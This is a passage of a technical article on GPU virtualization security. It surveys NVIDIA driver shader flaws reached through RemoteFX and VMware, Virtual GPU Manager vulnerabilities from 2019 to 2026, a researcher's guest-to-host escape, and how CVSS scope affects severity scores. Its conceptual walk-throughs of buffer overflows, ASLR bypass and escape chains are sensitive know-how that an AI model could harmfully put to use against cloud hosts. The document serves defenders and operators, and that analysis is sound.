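Attackers seem to have exploited at least one of the flaws. CIRCL's *CVE-2020-1040* (2020), a record kept by Luxembourg's computer incident response center, gives that flaw a CVSS score of 9.0 and shows that CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, added it to a catalog of known exploited vulnerabilities on November 3, 2021. The attacks may have happened much earlier. The record does not describe the attacks or their victims, and it lists use in ransomware campaigns as unknown. The listing is reasonable evidence that someone exploited the flaw, but not that a cloud customer broke into a provider's host.

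### Bania's shader findings in NVIDIA drivers

Bania had been reporting similar flaws in NVIDIA's Windows driver since at least 2018. Cisco Talos' *Nvidia D3D10 Driver Pixel Shader Heap Memory Corruption Vulnerability* (2018) describes a pixel shader that corrupted the driver's memory. Like RemoteFX, VMware's products can pass a guest's 3D graphics work to the host's driver, so a guest could trigger the flaw on the host, crashing VMware and potentially allowing an escape.

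VMware (2018) warned in October of that year that a shader containing an endless loop could make a guest unresponsive and, in some cases, hang other virtual machines or the host, all without corrupting memory. Checking sizes and addresses is not enough to prevent this, because a compiler can translate such a shader correctly and still produce a harmful program. The GPU or its scheduler also has to stop work that runs too long.

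In 2019, Cisco Talos showed that a flaw in VMware's software let a malformed shader crash the process that runs a guest. On its own, this was a denial of service. If the machine had an NVIDIA card, a second flaw, CVE-2019-5684 in NVIDIA's driver, could turn the crash into code execution on the host. Bania tested the NVIDIA flaws with a Quadro K620 card and VMware Workstation, which runs virtual machines on a PC.

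According to SecurityWeek, VMware said that customers could block exploitation of CVE-2019-5684 by installing either VMware's patches or NVIDIA's updated driver, or by turning off 3D acceleration. 3D acceleration was on by default in VMware's desktop products but off in ESXi, its server hypervisor, so an ESXi server was at risk only if an administrator had enabled it.

The clearest public record of an NVIDIA shader flaw affecting a RemoteFX host dates from March 2020. Cisco Talos' *NVIDIA D3D10 Driver nvwgf2umx_cfg.dll nvwg DCL_CONSTANT_BUFFER code execution vulnerability* (2020) describes a shader that declares a constant buffer, which holds values the shader can read but not change. The driver used the buffer's number to calculate where to write, even if that number was above the permitted maximum. The crash record shows NVIDIA's library failing inside rdvgm.exe, the RemoteFX process on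 the Hyper-V host. The advisory for this flaw, CVE-2020-5981, came out on September 30, 2020, about eleven weeks after Microsoft disabled RemoteFX.

### CVE-2022-28181 and CVE-2022-28182

Bania reported four more vulnerabilities to NVIDIA in January 2022, all affecting version 496.76 of the Windows driver. NVIDIA released fixes on May 16. The advisories, published around the same time, each give a CVSS score of 8.5.

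A shader declares how many temporary registers it has and selects them by number. In CVE-2022-28181, a shader could select a register outside the declared range and cause the driver to write to an arbitrary memory address, according to Cisco Talos' *NVIDIA nvwgf2umx_cfg.dll shader DCL_INDEXABLE memory corruption vulnerability* (2022).

CVE-2022-28182 covers the other three findings. One Cisco Talos advisory describes a malformed hull shader, a type of shader that helps divide a surface into smaller pieces. The driver took a loop's limit from the shader's declaration of a range of registers. Each pass through the loop wrote to memory, so a false limit could carry the writes past the end of the buffer. Cisco Talos' *NVIDIA nvwgf2umx_cfg.dll shader DCL_RESOURCE_STRUCTURED memory corruption vulnerability* (2022) describes how the driver calculated a write address from a number in the declaration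 of a data resource, which gave an attacker partial control over the address.

Bania triggered these flaws from a Hyper-V guest through RemoteFX, and the faulty code ran in rdvgm.exe on the host. The advisories say only that guests on VMware, QEMU or VirtualBox could "potentially" trigger them, and that an attack from a web browser was theoretically possible. By then Microsoft had removed RemoteFX from updated systems, so up-to-date Hyper-V servers were not exposed by this route. Cisco Talos noted that some older machines might still have RemoteFX.

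According to the 2022 advisories, the test led to "executing the vulnerable code" on the host. This means that the faulty part of NVIDIA's driver processed the guest's shader there, not that Bania ran a program of their own choosing. The crash records published in 2022 come from a stand-alone test program, not from rdvgm.exe. The advisories are good evidence that a guest could corrupt memory in a host process, but a full escape would need further work, such as turning a controlled write into control of the process.

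Descriptions of the flaws also differ on where the damage occurs. A summary by Cisco Talos says that an attacker could write to memory "on the card", but the crash records show a library on the CPU writing to the memory of its own process. SC Media places CVE-2022-28181 in the driver's kernel mode layer and CVE-2022-28182 in its DirectX 11 user mode driver, but the crash record for CVE-2022-28181 also points to the user mode library. An attacker who takes over an ordinary process, rather than the kernel, may need a second flaw to control the host. The kernel label alone is not enough to conclude that Bania had shown a takeover of the host's kernel.

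After NVIDIA fixed these flaws, Cisco Talos disclosed three more shader findings in 2023 under CVE-2022-34671, again triggering them through RemoteFX. NVIDIA credits Bania with seven more CVEs from 2024 in its list of acknowledgements, which does not describe the flaws.

None of these reports demonstrates an escape from NVIDIA vGPU. There, the guest has its own copy of the driver, so a compiler that mishandles a shader corrupts memory in the guest, which the tenant may already control.

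### virtio-nvgpu and forwarding at a lower level

virtio-nvgpu, a recent project from the company Nestri Labs, forwards requests to the host without sending it shaders to compile. Linuxiac's *virtio-nvgpu Brings Shared NVIDIA GPU Access to Linux KVM Guests* (2026) reports that Nestri is developing it for streaming games from virtual machines and has shown four guests sharing one GeForce RTX 3060, a consumer card. In Nestri's own benchmarks, typical frames take at most about 2% longer than without virtualization.

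The guest uses NVIDIA's ordinary user-space drivers, which run outside the kernel. A special kernel driver in the guest takes the requests they would normally make to NVIDIA's kernel driver and forwards them to that driver on the host. Most of the GPU work stays inside the guest. The user-space drivers normally include the shader compiler, so compiler bugs like those Bania found should affect only the guest that supplied the shader.

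The host's kernel driver still has to process requests from a guest, and a bug there could be worse than one in rdvgm.exe because it might give an attacker direct control of the host's kernel. The driver already accepts requests from ordinary Linux programs, so NVIDIA had reason to design it with some distrust of them. But containers on a GPU server rely on the same driver to keep them apart, so for GPU requests, virtio-nvgpu may offer protection closer to a container's than to that of a virtual machine with its own GPU.

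The project's developers do not present it as a secure replacement for passthrough. Linuxiac reports that it is still experimental and does not provide the same isolation as VFIO passthrough. It also works only with NVIDIA driver versions whose request layout it supports.

gVisor, a substitute kernel for isolating containers, takes a similar approach. gVisor's *Nvidia Driver Proxy* (2023) proposed forwarding requests from a sandboxed program to NVIDIA's driver on the host so that the program could use CUDA. The proposal lists isolation of GPU workloads beyond what the driver and hardware already provide as a non-goal. A sandbox can limit what a program does with the rest of the host while offering little extra protection against a flaw in the GPU driver.

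The designs differ mainly in how much of the driver they leave in the guest:

| Design | Where the shader compiler runs | Host software that handles guest requests |
|---|---|---|
| RemoteFX vGPU | Host process | RemoteFX and the GPU maker's full driver |
| 3D acceleration in VMware Workstation | Host process | VMware's graphics code and the GPU maker's full driver |
| virtio-nvgpu | Guest | The project's virtual device and NVIDIA's kernel driver |
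| NVIDIA vGPU | Guest | The Virtual GPU Manager, with GSP firmware on newer GPUs |

### Removing the design or repairing each flaw

Faced with the same kind of problem, VMware kept 3D acceleration and patched its products, while Microsoft removed RemoteFX. VMware's 2019 patches could block the attack on CVE-2019-5684 even if a customer had not updated NVIDIA's driver, so a hypervisor maker can stop some dangerous shaders before they reach the driver. But to do this for every flaw, it would need to anticipate mistakes in compilers written by several other companies.

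The history of these flaws suggests that this is hard to keep up. Declarations of indexed temporary registers triggered flaws in NVIDIA's driver in 2019, in Intel's compiler in 2020 and in NVIDIA's driver again in 2022. The bugs may well have been different, but all came from trusting a number in much the same part of a shader. Graphics drivers also change often to support new chips and features, and those changes can introduce mistakes after a careful review.

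Disabling RemoteFX protected hosts from flaws that nobody had published yet. After Microsoft disabled the feature in July 2020, Cisco Talos published at least eight more NVIDIA driver flaws that a guest could trigger through it. If a Hyper-V server had Microsoft's updates installed and RemoteFX left off, a guest could not use RemoteFX to exploit any of them, even if the server's NVIDIA driver was out of date. With driver patches alone, the operator would have had to install each new driver in time.

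Removal may not always be the better choice. RemoteFX was easier for Microsoft to remove than a central product would have been, because the company had already stopped developing it and could offer passthrough instead. Some customers still lost the ability to share a GPU. The same decision would be much harder for a cloud provider whose prices depend on dividing each GPU among several tenants.

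## Flaws in the Virtual GPU Manager from 2019 to 2025

NVIDIA vGPU leaves the shader compiler in the guest, so a hostile tenant's main software route to the host is through the management requests that the Virtual GPU Manager accepts. NVIDIA has published flaws in the manager since 2019, and most of them arose because the host failed to check something in a request. Some were missing checks on a length, and others were missing checks on whether the guest was entitled to what it requested.

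Little public information exists about these flaws. A typical record describes the cause in one sentence and gives the affected versions, a severity score and perhaps a code from the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), a standard catalogue of software mistakes. It also lists the harm that an attack "may lead to", but this is an estimate, and there may never have been a working attack that caused that harm. Qian's talk from 2021 is still the fullest public account of how a guest's message can compromise the manager.

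### Lengths and positions that the host did not check

A guest's request often contains numbers that describe the rest of the request, such as the length of a field or the position of an entry in a table. The host has to check each number against the host's own limits before using it. Otherwise the host may write past the end of the memory it set aside and damage whatever comes next, or read past the end and send the guest data it should not see.

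In June 2020, NVIDIA fixed several flaws in the vGPU plugin with vGPU releases 8.4, 9.4 and 10.3. GCVE (2020), a public vulnerability database, says that in CVE-2020-5968 the plugin failed to keep operations within the boundaries of a resource, such as memory or a file, accessed through an index or pointer. Security Affairs' *NVIDIA addressed multiple code execution issues in GPU Drivers* lists three more plugin flaws from the same batch. In CVE-2020-5970 the plugin did not validate the size of its input, and in CVE-2020-5971 it read memory beyond the end of a buffer. CVE-2020-5969 was a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of two operations, but NVIDIA has not explained which operations caused it.

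Two similar flaws followed in January 2021. In one, the plugin did not validate a data size, according to Vicarius' *CVE-2021-1058* (2021). In the other, CVE-2021-1060, it did not validate an index. An unchecked index can do as much damage as an unchecked length. If the host keeps a table of 16 entries and a guest requests a change to entry 40, the host may write to an address well beyond the table.

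In April 2021 NVIDIA fixed CVE-2021-1081, another flaw caused by an unchecked input length. CIRCL's *cve-2021-1081* (2021) places the flaw in both the guest's kernel driver and the plugin. Only the plugin matters to the provider, because a hostile tenant can replace the guest's driver.

The same type of mistake was still turning up years later. CVE-2024-0099 allowed a guest to cause a buffer overrun in the host. Vulners' *CVE-2024-0099* (2024) dates it to June 2024 and lists code execution and higher privileges among the possible results. In July 2025 NVIDIA disclosed two stack buffer overflows that a malicious guest could cause, CVE-2025-23283 and CVE-2025-23284. The stack holds the temporary data of the function a program is running and the address the program should return to afterwards. An overflow there is especially dangerous because it can change that address and so divert the program.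 According to Tenable's *NVIDIA Virtual GPU Manager Multiple Vulnerabilities (July 2025)* (2025), CVE-2025-23283 affects only "Linux-style hypervisors".

In early August 2025, CISA knew of no exploitation of CVE-2025-23284 but rated its possible technical impact as total (GCVE, 2025). The GCVE record lists only NVIDIA's R570 driver branch as affected, although other flaws in the July batch also affected the older R535 branch. This suggests that newer code introduced the overflow and that it had not been in the manager since 2020. If so, NVIDIA was still writing handlers with this mistake several years after Qian had demonstrated an escape.

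### An invented example of a missing length check

The numbers and memory layout in this example are invented. Suppose the host sets aside a 256-byte buffer for a request's parameters. Immediately after the buffer, it stores the 8-byte address where it will write its reply, followed by other data that the process needs.

A guest sends a 432-byte message with a 32-byte header and 400 bytes of parameters. The header contains the total size, and a field in the message gives the parameter length as 400 bytes. The host first checks that the message is between 32 and 4,096 bytes, a rule it applies to every message, as in the plugin that Qian studied. The message passes, and the handler then uses the length given in the message to copy 400 bytes into the 256-byte buffer.

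| Bytes from the start of the buffer | What the host keeps there | What the copy leaves there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 255 | Space for parameters | The first 256 bytes from the guest, as intended |
| 256 to 263 | The address for the reply | The next 8 bytes from the guest |
| 264 to 399 | Other data of the host process | The last 136 bytes from the guest |

When the handler finishes, it writes the reply to an address that the guest supplied. A random address will probably crash the process, but a carefully chosen one may cause the host to overwrite data that affects what it does next.

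To prevent this, the handler has to compare the declared length with the size of the destination before copying. Since 400 is more than 256, it should return an error without writing to the buffer. The general rule cannot replace this check because it applies to all messages, while the size of the destination varies between requests.

The handler also needs to compare the declared length with the amount of data that arrived. If another message declared 200 bytes of parameters but carried only 40, it would pass the first comparison because the declared length fits in the buffer, but the handler would read 160 bytes past the end of the message. Qian found that the plugin reused one 4,096-byte buffer for every message it received. With such a design, the extra bytes could be left over from an earlier message, and the handler might treat them as valid parameters.

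CVE-2024-0146, which NVIDIA disclosed in January 2025, is probably the published flaw closest to this example. NVIDIA's description mentions only memory corruption caused by a malicious guest, but NVD's *CVE-2024-0146 Detail* (2025), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, classifies the weakness as copying a buffer without checking the size of the input.

### Qian's escape from a guest

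Qian reported three flaws to NVIDIA in February 2021. Two of them, CVE-2021-1082 and CVE-2021-1084, let a guest make the host access memory out of bounds. The third, CVE-2021-1087, leaked information. NVIDIA fixed all three in April.

As in the invented example, the plugin checked the size of the whole message on arrival but did not limit the size of a later copy in its handler for DMA control requests.

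An overflow alone often only crashes a program, because modern systems use address space layout randomization (ASLR). ASLR places parts of a program at unpredictable locations in memory, so an attacker doesn't know which address to target. CIRCL's *CVE-2021-1087 (GCVE-0-2021-1087)* (2021) describes a flaw that let an attacker retrieve information from the plugin that might lead to an ASLR bypass. According to Qian, a reply to the guest contained an address from the host process's stack.

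Qian also found that the manager used some standard protections poorly. The addresses of the libraries and stack were randomized, but the main program always loaded at the same address. The manager created each guest's process by copying an existing one, so the memory layout hardly changed between starts. Data on the stack could also run as code, which well-protected software normally prevents. Qian combined the flaws under these conditions to take control of the host process, which ran as root.

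This result shows that the list of harms in an advisory can mislead. Positive Technologies' *PT-2021-13480 · Nvidia · Nvidia Gpu Driver* (2021) repeats NVIDIA's description of CVE-2021-1084, which lists information disclosure, data tampering and denial of service but not code execution. An operator who relied on that list might have delayed an update that blocked a working escape. Such a list can also overstate the danger, since NVIDIA lists code execution for many flaws that nobody is known to have exploited.

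For the escape, Qian had to replace the guest's kernel driver to send the malformed messages, which requires administrative rights in the virtual machine. Cloud tenants usually have those rights, but an ordinary user would first have to gain them. Qian also worked on the older design, so an attacker would need to find new flaws on a GPU where the firmware reads the guest's messages first.

Qian mentioned another flaw, found by fuzzing, that the escape did not use and that NVIDIA planned to fix at the end of July 2021. NVIDIA credits Qian in its public acknowledgements with two further CVEs from that year, CVE-2021-1099 and CVE-2021-1100. It credits its own product security team with CVE-2021-1081, the unchecked length it fixed alongside Qian's first three flaws. The team may have found it while looking for mistakes like those Qian reported, but NVIDIA has not said how the team found it.

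### Resources that survived the guest's driver

When a guest's driver loads, the host creates records for the guest, allocates memory and issues handles, which are numbers the driver uses in later requests to refer to those resources. When the driver unloads, the host should release all of this and stop accepting the old handles.

In CVE-2021-1098, the plugin did not release some resources when a guest asked to unload its driver. According to Tenable's *CVE-2021-1098* (2021), a malicious guest could reuse them to perform operations that might disclose or alter data or cause a denial of service. NVIDIA fixed the flaw in July 2021 in releases 8.8, 11.5 and 12.3.

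Reuse is a security problem because the host acts as if the old session is over. For example, it might give the same GPU memory to a new owner while a leftover record still connects that memory to the old handle. When the guest sends a request with the old handle, the host finds that record and accepts the request. Every length in the message may be correct, but the host's records still contain a permission that should have ended.

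NVIDIA has not published which resources the plugin kept or whether they could have led to another tenant's data. The guest may have been able to reach only resources left over from its own use, which would make the flaw much less serious for other tenants. The advisory mentions disclosure and tampering, which suggests something worse, but Qian's case shows that the effects listed in advisories are weak evidence.

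This kind of cleanup is hard because the guest controls when it happens. A tenant can load and unload the driver as often as they like, unload it in the middle of another request, or stop the virtual machine without sending an unload message. The host therefore needs its own list of everything it has created for each guest, so that it can clean up without relying on the guest. Testing with malformed messages would probably miss the problem, since each message is valid and only their order causes the fault.

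### Requests that the guest had no right to make

In some flaws, the host grants a well-formed request from the guest for something the guest should not have. These flaws do not involve bad lengths or stale records.

The earliest example in this period is CVE-2019-5697, which affected all versions of the manager at the time. According to *CVE 2019-5697* on Launchpad, the software development site run by the makers of Ubuntu, the manager might grant a guest access to memory it did not own. The entry lists information disclosure and denial of service as results but not tampering, so the guest may have been able to read the memory but not change it.

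Two later flaws let a guest allocate resources without authorization. The first was CVE-2022-31609, and Launchpad's *CVE 2024-0077* describes the same failure in the vGPU plugin. The resources might have been GPU memory beyond the guest's share, which would mainly hurt other guests, or a kind of object that only the host should be able to create. NVIDIA lists code execution and privilege escalation among the possible results of the 2024 flaw, which suggests the second, more serious possibility.

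In other cases the guest could perform an operation reserved for the host. In June 2020, SecurityWeek reported one such flaw, CVE-2020-5973, which it said could cause denial of service. Vumetric's *Vulnerabilities > Nvidia > Virtual GPU* lists another from June 2024, CVE-2024-0084, which let the guest operating system execute privileged operations. A third, CVE-2024-0085, let "unprivileged users" execute privileged operations on the host. The wording does not make clear whether those users were inside a guest or already had accounts on the host, a distinction that matters greatly to a cloud provider.

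These flaws arise partly because the manager acts for several guests with privileges that none of them has. For example, guest A might send a request that names a block of memory belonging to guest B. The block exists, its length is correct, and the manager is allowed to use it. If the manager passes the request to the host's kernel driver, the request appears legitimate because it comes from a privileged NVIDIA process. The manager is best placed to check whether guest A owns the block because it can identify the sender from the connection on which the request arrived. It can't rely on an identity given in the request itself, since a guest could write any identity there.

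Better programming tools would help less here than with overflows. A memory-safe programming language would stop the copy in the invented example from overwriting the reply address, but it cannot detect that block 12 belongs to guest B. Automated tests can also miss these mistakes, because nothing crashes when the host carries out a request it should have refused. To find them, a tester needs to know the rules for who may do what, which outsiders mostly have to guess when the software is closed.

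### The uninitialized pointer reported from VU Amsterdam

The last flaw of the period, CVE-2025-23352, is an uninitialized pointer. Memory set aside for a pointer may still hold old data, so the program must store a valid address there before using the pointer. If an unusual request triggers code that skips this step, the program treats the old data as an address.

Aqua Security's *CVE-2025-23352* (2025) explains that the leftover value in an uninitialized pointer might not be a valid memory address and that the program could read or write somewhere unexpected. Often the program just crashes. The danger is greater if an attacker can influence the leftover value, perhaps by sending an earlier request that puts chosen data in the same part of memory. Programmers can prevent the problem by giving every pointer a harmless starting value and checking it before use, and many compilers can insert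 the starting values automatically.

The manager had contained this mistake before. In June 2020, SecurityWeek reported that the plugin left some local pointer variables uninitialized and might later free them, so it could try to release memory at a meaningless address. NVIDIA expected that flaw, CVE-2020-5972, to cause only a denial of service. For the 2025 flaw, NVIDIA's *Security Bulletin* (2025), dated October 9, also lists code execution, escalation of privileges, information disclosure and data tampering.

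NVIDIA credits Giovanni Di Santi, Andrea Di Dio and Cristiano Giuffrida of VU Amsterdam with discovering the flaw. Di Dio belongs to VUSec, the university's systems security group, and started a PhD there in 2022 under Giuffrida and Herbert Bos. VUSec's page *Andrea Di Dio* lists operating systems, microarchitectural security and memory safety as Di Dio's main interests. The three do not appear to have published a paper or given a talk about the flaw.

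The public record doesn't identify the request that triggers CVE-2025-23352, the GPUs or hypervisors on which the researchers tested it, or how they found it. It is also unclear whether they took control of a host, crashed one, or only showed that the manager used a bad pointer. RedGem's *CVE-2025-23352* (2025) lists manager version 580.82.02 as affected. According to heise's *Malicious code gaps in Nvidia GPU drivers closed*, that month's updates were vGPU 16.12, 18.5 and 19.2, and no attacks had been reported yet.

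Qian gave the 2021 talk after NVIDIA had released its fixes, but an operator who had not yet installed them could have learned from it which requests were dangerous. No comparable details are public for CVE-2025-23352, so operators could only install the new release. Keeping the details private makes it harder for attackers to target hosts that have not been updated. Attackers can still compare the old and new versions of the manager to find what NVIDIA changed, though, and they have more reason than most customers to do so.

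### Flaws that affect other tenants but leave the host intact

A guest can harm other guests on the same host without corrupting the host's memory. Such flaws usually get lower severity scores because the attacker doesn't gain control of anything, but that may matter little to a tenant whose work stops.

Two of these flaws involve what NVIDIA calls global resources, which presumably belong to the whole GPU rather than to one guest, such as a setting or a common pool of memory. The UAE Cyber Security Council warned in April 2025 that CVE-2025-23245 allowed a guest to access these resources and potentially cause a denial of service. NVIDIA disclosed CVE-2025-23285 in July with almost the same description. GCVE (2025) classifies the July flaw as an incorrect permission on a critical resource. NVIDIA may have missed a second way to reach the same resource in its April fix, or the two flaws may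 involve different resources.

A guest can take too much of a shared resource that it is entitled to use. The April warning also covered CVE-2025-23246, which let a guest consume resources without limit. GCVE (2024) describes an earlier flaw, CVE-2024-0094, as improper control of how frequently an untrusted guest interacts with the host, again resulting in denial of service. The flaw affected Linux hosts running vGPU releases up to 13.10, 16.5 and 17.1.

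The host spends some time on every request, even one that it rejects, so a guest can keep it busy by sending valid requests in a tight loop. In the design that Qian studied, each guest had its own manager process, which should confine some of the damage to the guest that caused it. But those processes all relied on one kernel driver and one GPU, so a flood of requests could still delay other guests. The remedy is to give each guest a quota and have the host slow down or refuse requests above it. If the quota is too low, it will also slow down legitimate programs that allocate memory often.

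According to GCVE (2025), CVE-2025-23290 could let a guest read global GPU metrics that might be affected by work in other virtual machines. NVIDIA gave it a severity score of only 2.5 and did not name the metrics. If they included how busy the GPU was, a tenant could subtract their own work from the total and estimate when a neighbour was active. This could be fairly informative with two tenants on a GPU, but with many it would be hard to tell which neighbour was active.

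Knowing when another tenant is busy may expose what they are doing. Jin, Guo and Zhang used traces of activity on a shared NVIDIA GPU to identify web pages that users of other virtual desktops were visiting. They measured the chip's address translation caches and did not use this flaw. Coarse metrics would probably reveal much less. The manager can avoid the problem by reporting only the guest's own usage, which is all that most tenants need.

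### Recurring mistakes and gaps in the record

Arranged by date, the flaws show how often the same mistakes came back:

| Published | Length or bounds | Ownership, privilege or cleanup | Uninitialized pointer | Shared resources or metrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | | CVE-2019-5697 | | |
| 2020 | CVE-2020-5968, -5970, -5971 | CVE-2020-5973 | CVE-2020-5972 | |
| 2021 | CVE-2021-1058, -1060, -1081, -1082, -1084 | CVE-2021-1098 | | |
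| 2022 | | CVE-2022-31609 | | |
| 2024 | CVE-2024-0099 | CVE-2024-0077, -0084, -0085 | | CVE-2024-0094 |
| 2025 | CVE-2024-0146, CVE-2025-23283, -23284 | | CVE-2025-23352 | CVE-2025-23245, -23246, -23285, -23290 |

The table is a selection, so the number of entries does not show a trend. Public counts are also unreliable. The stack.watch page *NVIDIA Virtual Gpu Manager* lists 3 flaws in 2019, 18 in 2020, 11 in 2021, none from 2022 to 2024, and 4 in 2025, which is half the number in the table for that year. The gap exists because databases filed flaws from those years under other product names. A provider that relied on an automatic alert for "Virtual GPU Manager" could have missed several years of fixes.

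It is also hard to say how thoroughly anyone has searched for these flaws. In its acknowledgements, NVIDIA credits only six of the flaws discussed here to outside researchers, five to Qian and one to the group in Amsterdam. It credits a few others to its own staff and names nobody for the rest, perhaps because its staff found them or the finders preferred to stay anonymous. Outsiders face practical obstacles as well as closed code. When Qian gave the talk, vGPU ran only on certain data center and high-end professional cards, and researchers had to get the software through NVIDIA's portal for business customers. Far more people have probably looked for flaws in web browsers than in the Virtual GPU Manager, because a researcher can test a browser on any laptop.

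## CVE-2026-24200 and how the severity of an escape is scored

In January and May 2026, NVIDIA disclosed three more memory errors in the Virtual GPU Manager and scored their severity out of 10: CVE-2025-33220 (7.8), CVE-2026-24200 (7.0) and CVE-2026-24201 (5.8). NVIDIA scored all three on the assumption that an attack would not cross a security boundary, even though the manager runs on the host and takes requests from guests. Many operators use such scores to decide which updates to install first, so it matters whether the assumption is right.

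### The flaws of January and May

According to NVD's *CVE-2025-33220 Detail* (2026), the January flaw lets a malicious guest make the manager access heap memory after the manager has freed it. The heap is memory that a program reserves and releases as it runs. Underhill (2026), in *Nvidia GPU Driver Flaws Enable Privilege Escalation Across Platforms*, wrote that a guest could potentially use the flaw to escape and compromise the hypervisor. The flaw affected VMware vSphere, XenServer, Red Hat's and Ubuntu's versions of KVM, and NVIDIA's Cloud Gaming software. NVIDIA knew of no attacks.

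CVE-2026-24200 is also a use after free, but of stack memory. Once a function returns, the next one can reuse its part of the stack, so a pointer to the first function's temporary data is safe only while that function is running. If the program saves the pointer somewhere that outlasts the function, it still holds the same address, but another function's data may now be there.

NVIDIA has not described how this happens in the manager, so the following example is invented. A handler keeps a record of a guest's request on the stack and adds a pointer to the record to a list of unfinished work, so that another part of the manager can fill in the result later. A bad parameter makes the handler return early with an error, without removing the pointer from the list. The guest's next request runs a different handler, which checks a length and stores it in the same place on the stack. When the result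 of the earlier request arrives, the manager writes it through the old pointer and overwrites the checked length. To prevent this, the handler has to remove the pointer before every return, or keep the record in memory that outlives the handler.

The third flaw, CVE-2026-24201, is an out-of-bounds access, which GCVE's *CVE-2026-24201* (2026) classifies as a write. NVIDIA's description does not specify whether the manager reads or writes. NVIDIA lists data tampering, denial of service and information disclosure as possible results, but not code execution. Its list for CVE-2021-1084 was much the same, yet Qian used that flaw in a working escape.

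### Affected releases and missing details

According to GCVE, CVE-2026-24201 affects vGPU releases up to 20.0, 19.4 and 16.13, and Cloud Gaming releases up to March 2026. MITRE's *CVE-2026-24200* (2026), the public record for the stack flaw, has nearly the same list, but some version numbers seem to be in the wrong rows. For Linux and VMware hosts, it lists release 19's limit next to release 20, and release 16's limit next to release 19. This is probably a copying mistake, because the same record lists release 20.0 as affected on Windows Server. An automatic tool that used those rows could mark a vulnerable host running 20.0 as safe.

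Operators who had updated after the January bulletin needed to update again. Dassault Systèmes, which makes engineering software, had responded to that bulletin by certifying vGPU 19.4 for virtual desktops in February (*January 2026*, 2026). NVIDIA published the next bulletin on May 19, and 19.4 was among the affected releases.

NVIDIA wrote only that "an attacker" could trigger the two May flaws, whereas the January description named a malicious guest. The attacker in May is probably also a guest, since guests are the manager's main source of untrusted input. NVIDIA also did not say which requests trigger the flaws, which GPUs it tested, or whether the faulty code is in the plugin or elsewhere in the manager. MITRE lists the source of the discovery as unknown.

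### What the CVSS fields measure

FIRST, the non-profit that maintains CVSS, requires anyone who publishes a score to also publish its vector, a line of abbreviations that records the choices behind the score. The vector for CVE-2025-33220 begins with AV:L/AC:L/PR:L/UI:N and continues with fields for scope and three kinds of harm.

AV, the attack vector, is "local" here, which means that the faulty component is not bound to the network and the attacker reaches it by reading, writing or running something on the system. AC, attack complexity, is low if an attacker can expect to succeed repeatedly and high if success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control. NVIDIA chose "high" for both May flaws without naming the conditions. For a stale stack pointer, one condition might be which functions run before the manager uses the pointer again.

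PR stands for privileges required. A tenant may have full administrative rights inside a guest, but FIRST measures privileges relative to the vulnerable component. The tenant has no special rights over the manager, so NVIDIA's choice of "low" seems right. UI:N means nobody else has to click or open anything.

S stands for scope, which is "changed" if a flaw in one component can harm something that a different security authority controls, such as another operating system with its own access rules. Otherwise it is "unchanged". The last three fields rate the harm to confidentiality, integrity and availability, and all three are high for the January flaw.

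### Calculating 7.8 and 8.8

The CVSS formula gives each choice a number. A high impact is 0.56, and three high impacts combine as 1 − (1 − 0.56)³ = 0.9148. The exploitability score is 8.22 multiplied by the numbers for attack vector (0.55), complexity (0.77), user interaction (0.85) and privileges. The number for low privileges is 0.62 when scope is unchanged and 0.68 when it is changed.

| Step | Scope unchanged | Scope changed |
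|---|---|---|
| Impact | 6.42 × 0.9148 = 5.873 | 7.52 × (0.9148 − 0.029) − 3.25 × (0.9148 − 0.02)¹⁵ = 6.048 |
| Exploitability | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 1.835 | 8.22 × 0.55 × 0.77 × 0.68 × 0.85 = 2.012 |
| Total | 5.873 + 1.835 = 7.708 | 1.08 × (6.048 + 2.012) = 8.705 |
| Score, rounded up to one decimal place | 7.8 | 8.8 |

Most of the extra point comes from the multiplier of 1.08, which applies only when scope is changed.

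According to Tenable, NVIDIA used the same vector to score the January flaw and CVE-2021-1098, in which the plugin kept resources after a guest's driver had unloaded. The next table shows how the scores would change if only the scope were different. All four flaws have a local attack vector, require low privileges and need no user interaction.

| Flaw | Attack complexity | Confidentiality, integrity, availability | Published score, scope unchanged | Score with scope changed |
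|---|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-2021-1098 | Low | High, high, high | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2025-33220 | Low | High, high, high | 7.8 | 8.8 |
| CVE-2026-24200 | High | High, high, high | 7.0 | 7.8 |
| CVE-2026-24201 | High | Low, low, high | 5.8 | 7.0 |

FIRST calls scores from 4.0 to 6.9 medium and scores from 7.0 to 8.9 high, so CVE-2026-24201 is the only one of the four that would change category. An operator who promises to fix "high" flaws within a set number of days would have to treat it as more urgent.

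### Is "local" fair to a flaw that any tenant can reach?

The usual complaint about the "local" rating is that anyone who rents a virtual machine can try the attack, perhaps from another continent. FIRST scores network attacks higher because it assumes that more people can attempt them. That assumption fits public clouds poorly, because providers sell "local" access.

Still, NVIDIA is following the scoring rules here. FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System v3.1* (2019), a set of worked examples, includes CVE-2012-1516, an escape from a VMware guest through a faulty RPC handler. The flaw scores 9.9, partly because FIRST rates its attack vector as "network". FIRST says VMware's process was bound to the network and could receive the messages remotely. A guest with a vGPU sends its messages through shared memory or the GPU, so "local" is the correct value. With a local vector and everything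 else the same, the VMware flaw would score 8.8.

The word "local" can still mislead customers. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, someone responsible for a financial company's GPU servers asked whether patching was mandatory on a closed network, given that the flaw was local. The question is reasonable if the company trusts everyone who can run code on those servers, but a cloud provider can't assume that of its tenants.

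### The dispute over scope

NVIDIA does not appear to have explained why it treats scope as unchanged. The best argument for this uses FIRST's definition, under which scope is unchanged if one security authority governs both the faulty component and whatever is harmed. The manager is host software. In the design Qian studied, the plugin ran as root on the host, so the host's operating system governed both the plugin and the files an attacker could reach through it. On this reading, scope is unchanged even though the attack starts in the guest.

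Government analysts have sometimes agreed. NVD's *CVE-2021-1098 Detail* shows that NIST scored that flaw 7.8, the same as NVIDIA did. In an audit of another company's scores, NVD changed one flaw's scope to "unchanged" because the description identified no security boundary that an attack would cross. By that standard, NVIDIA's vague wording for the May flaws supports a lower score, though this means a company can lower its scores by publishing less.

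FIRST's *User Guide* (2019), however, says that a flaw in a virtual machine that lets an attacker read or delete files on the host is a change of scope, because different authorities control the guest and the host. It adds that when an attack gets around a security boundary, the flaw is usually in the component that enforces the boundary. FIRST also marked the scope as changed in the VMware example, which is even closer to vGPU. There, too, each guest had its own process on the host side, and the flaw was in how that process handled RPCs.

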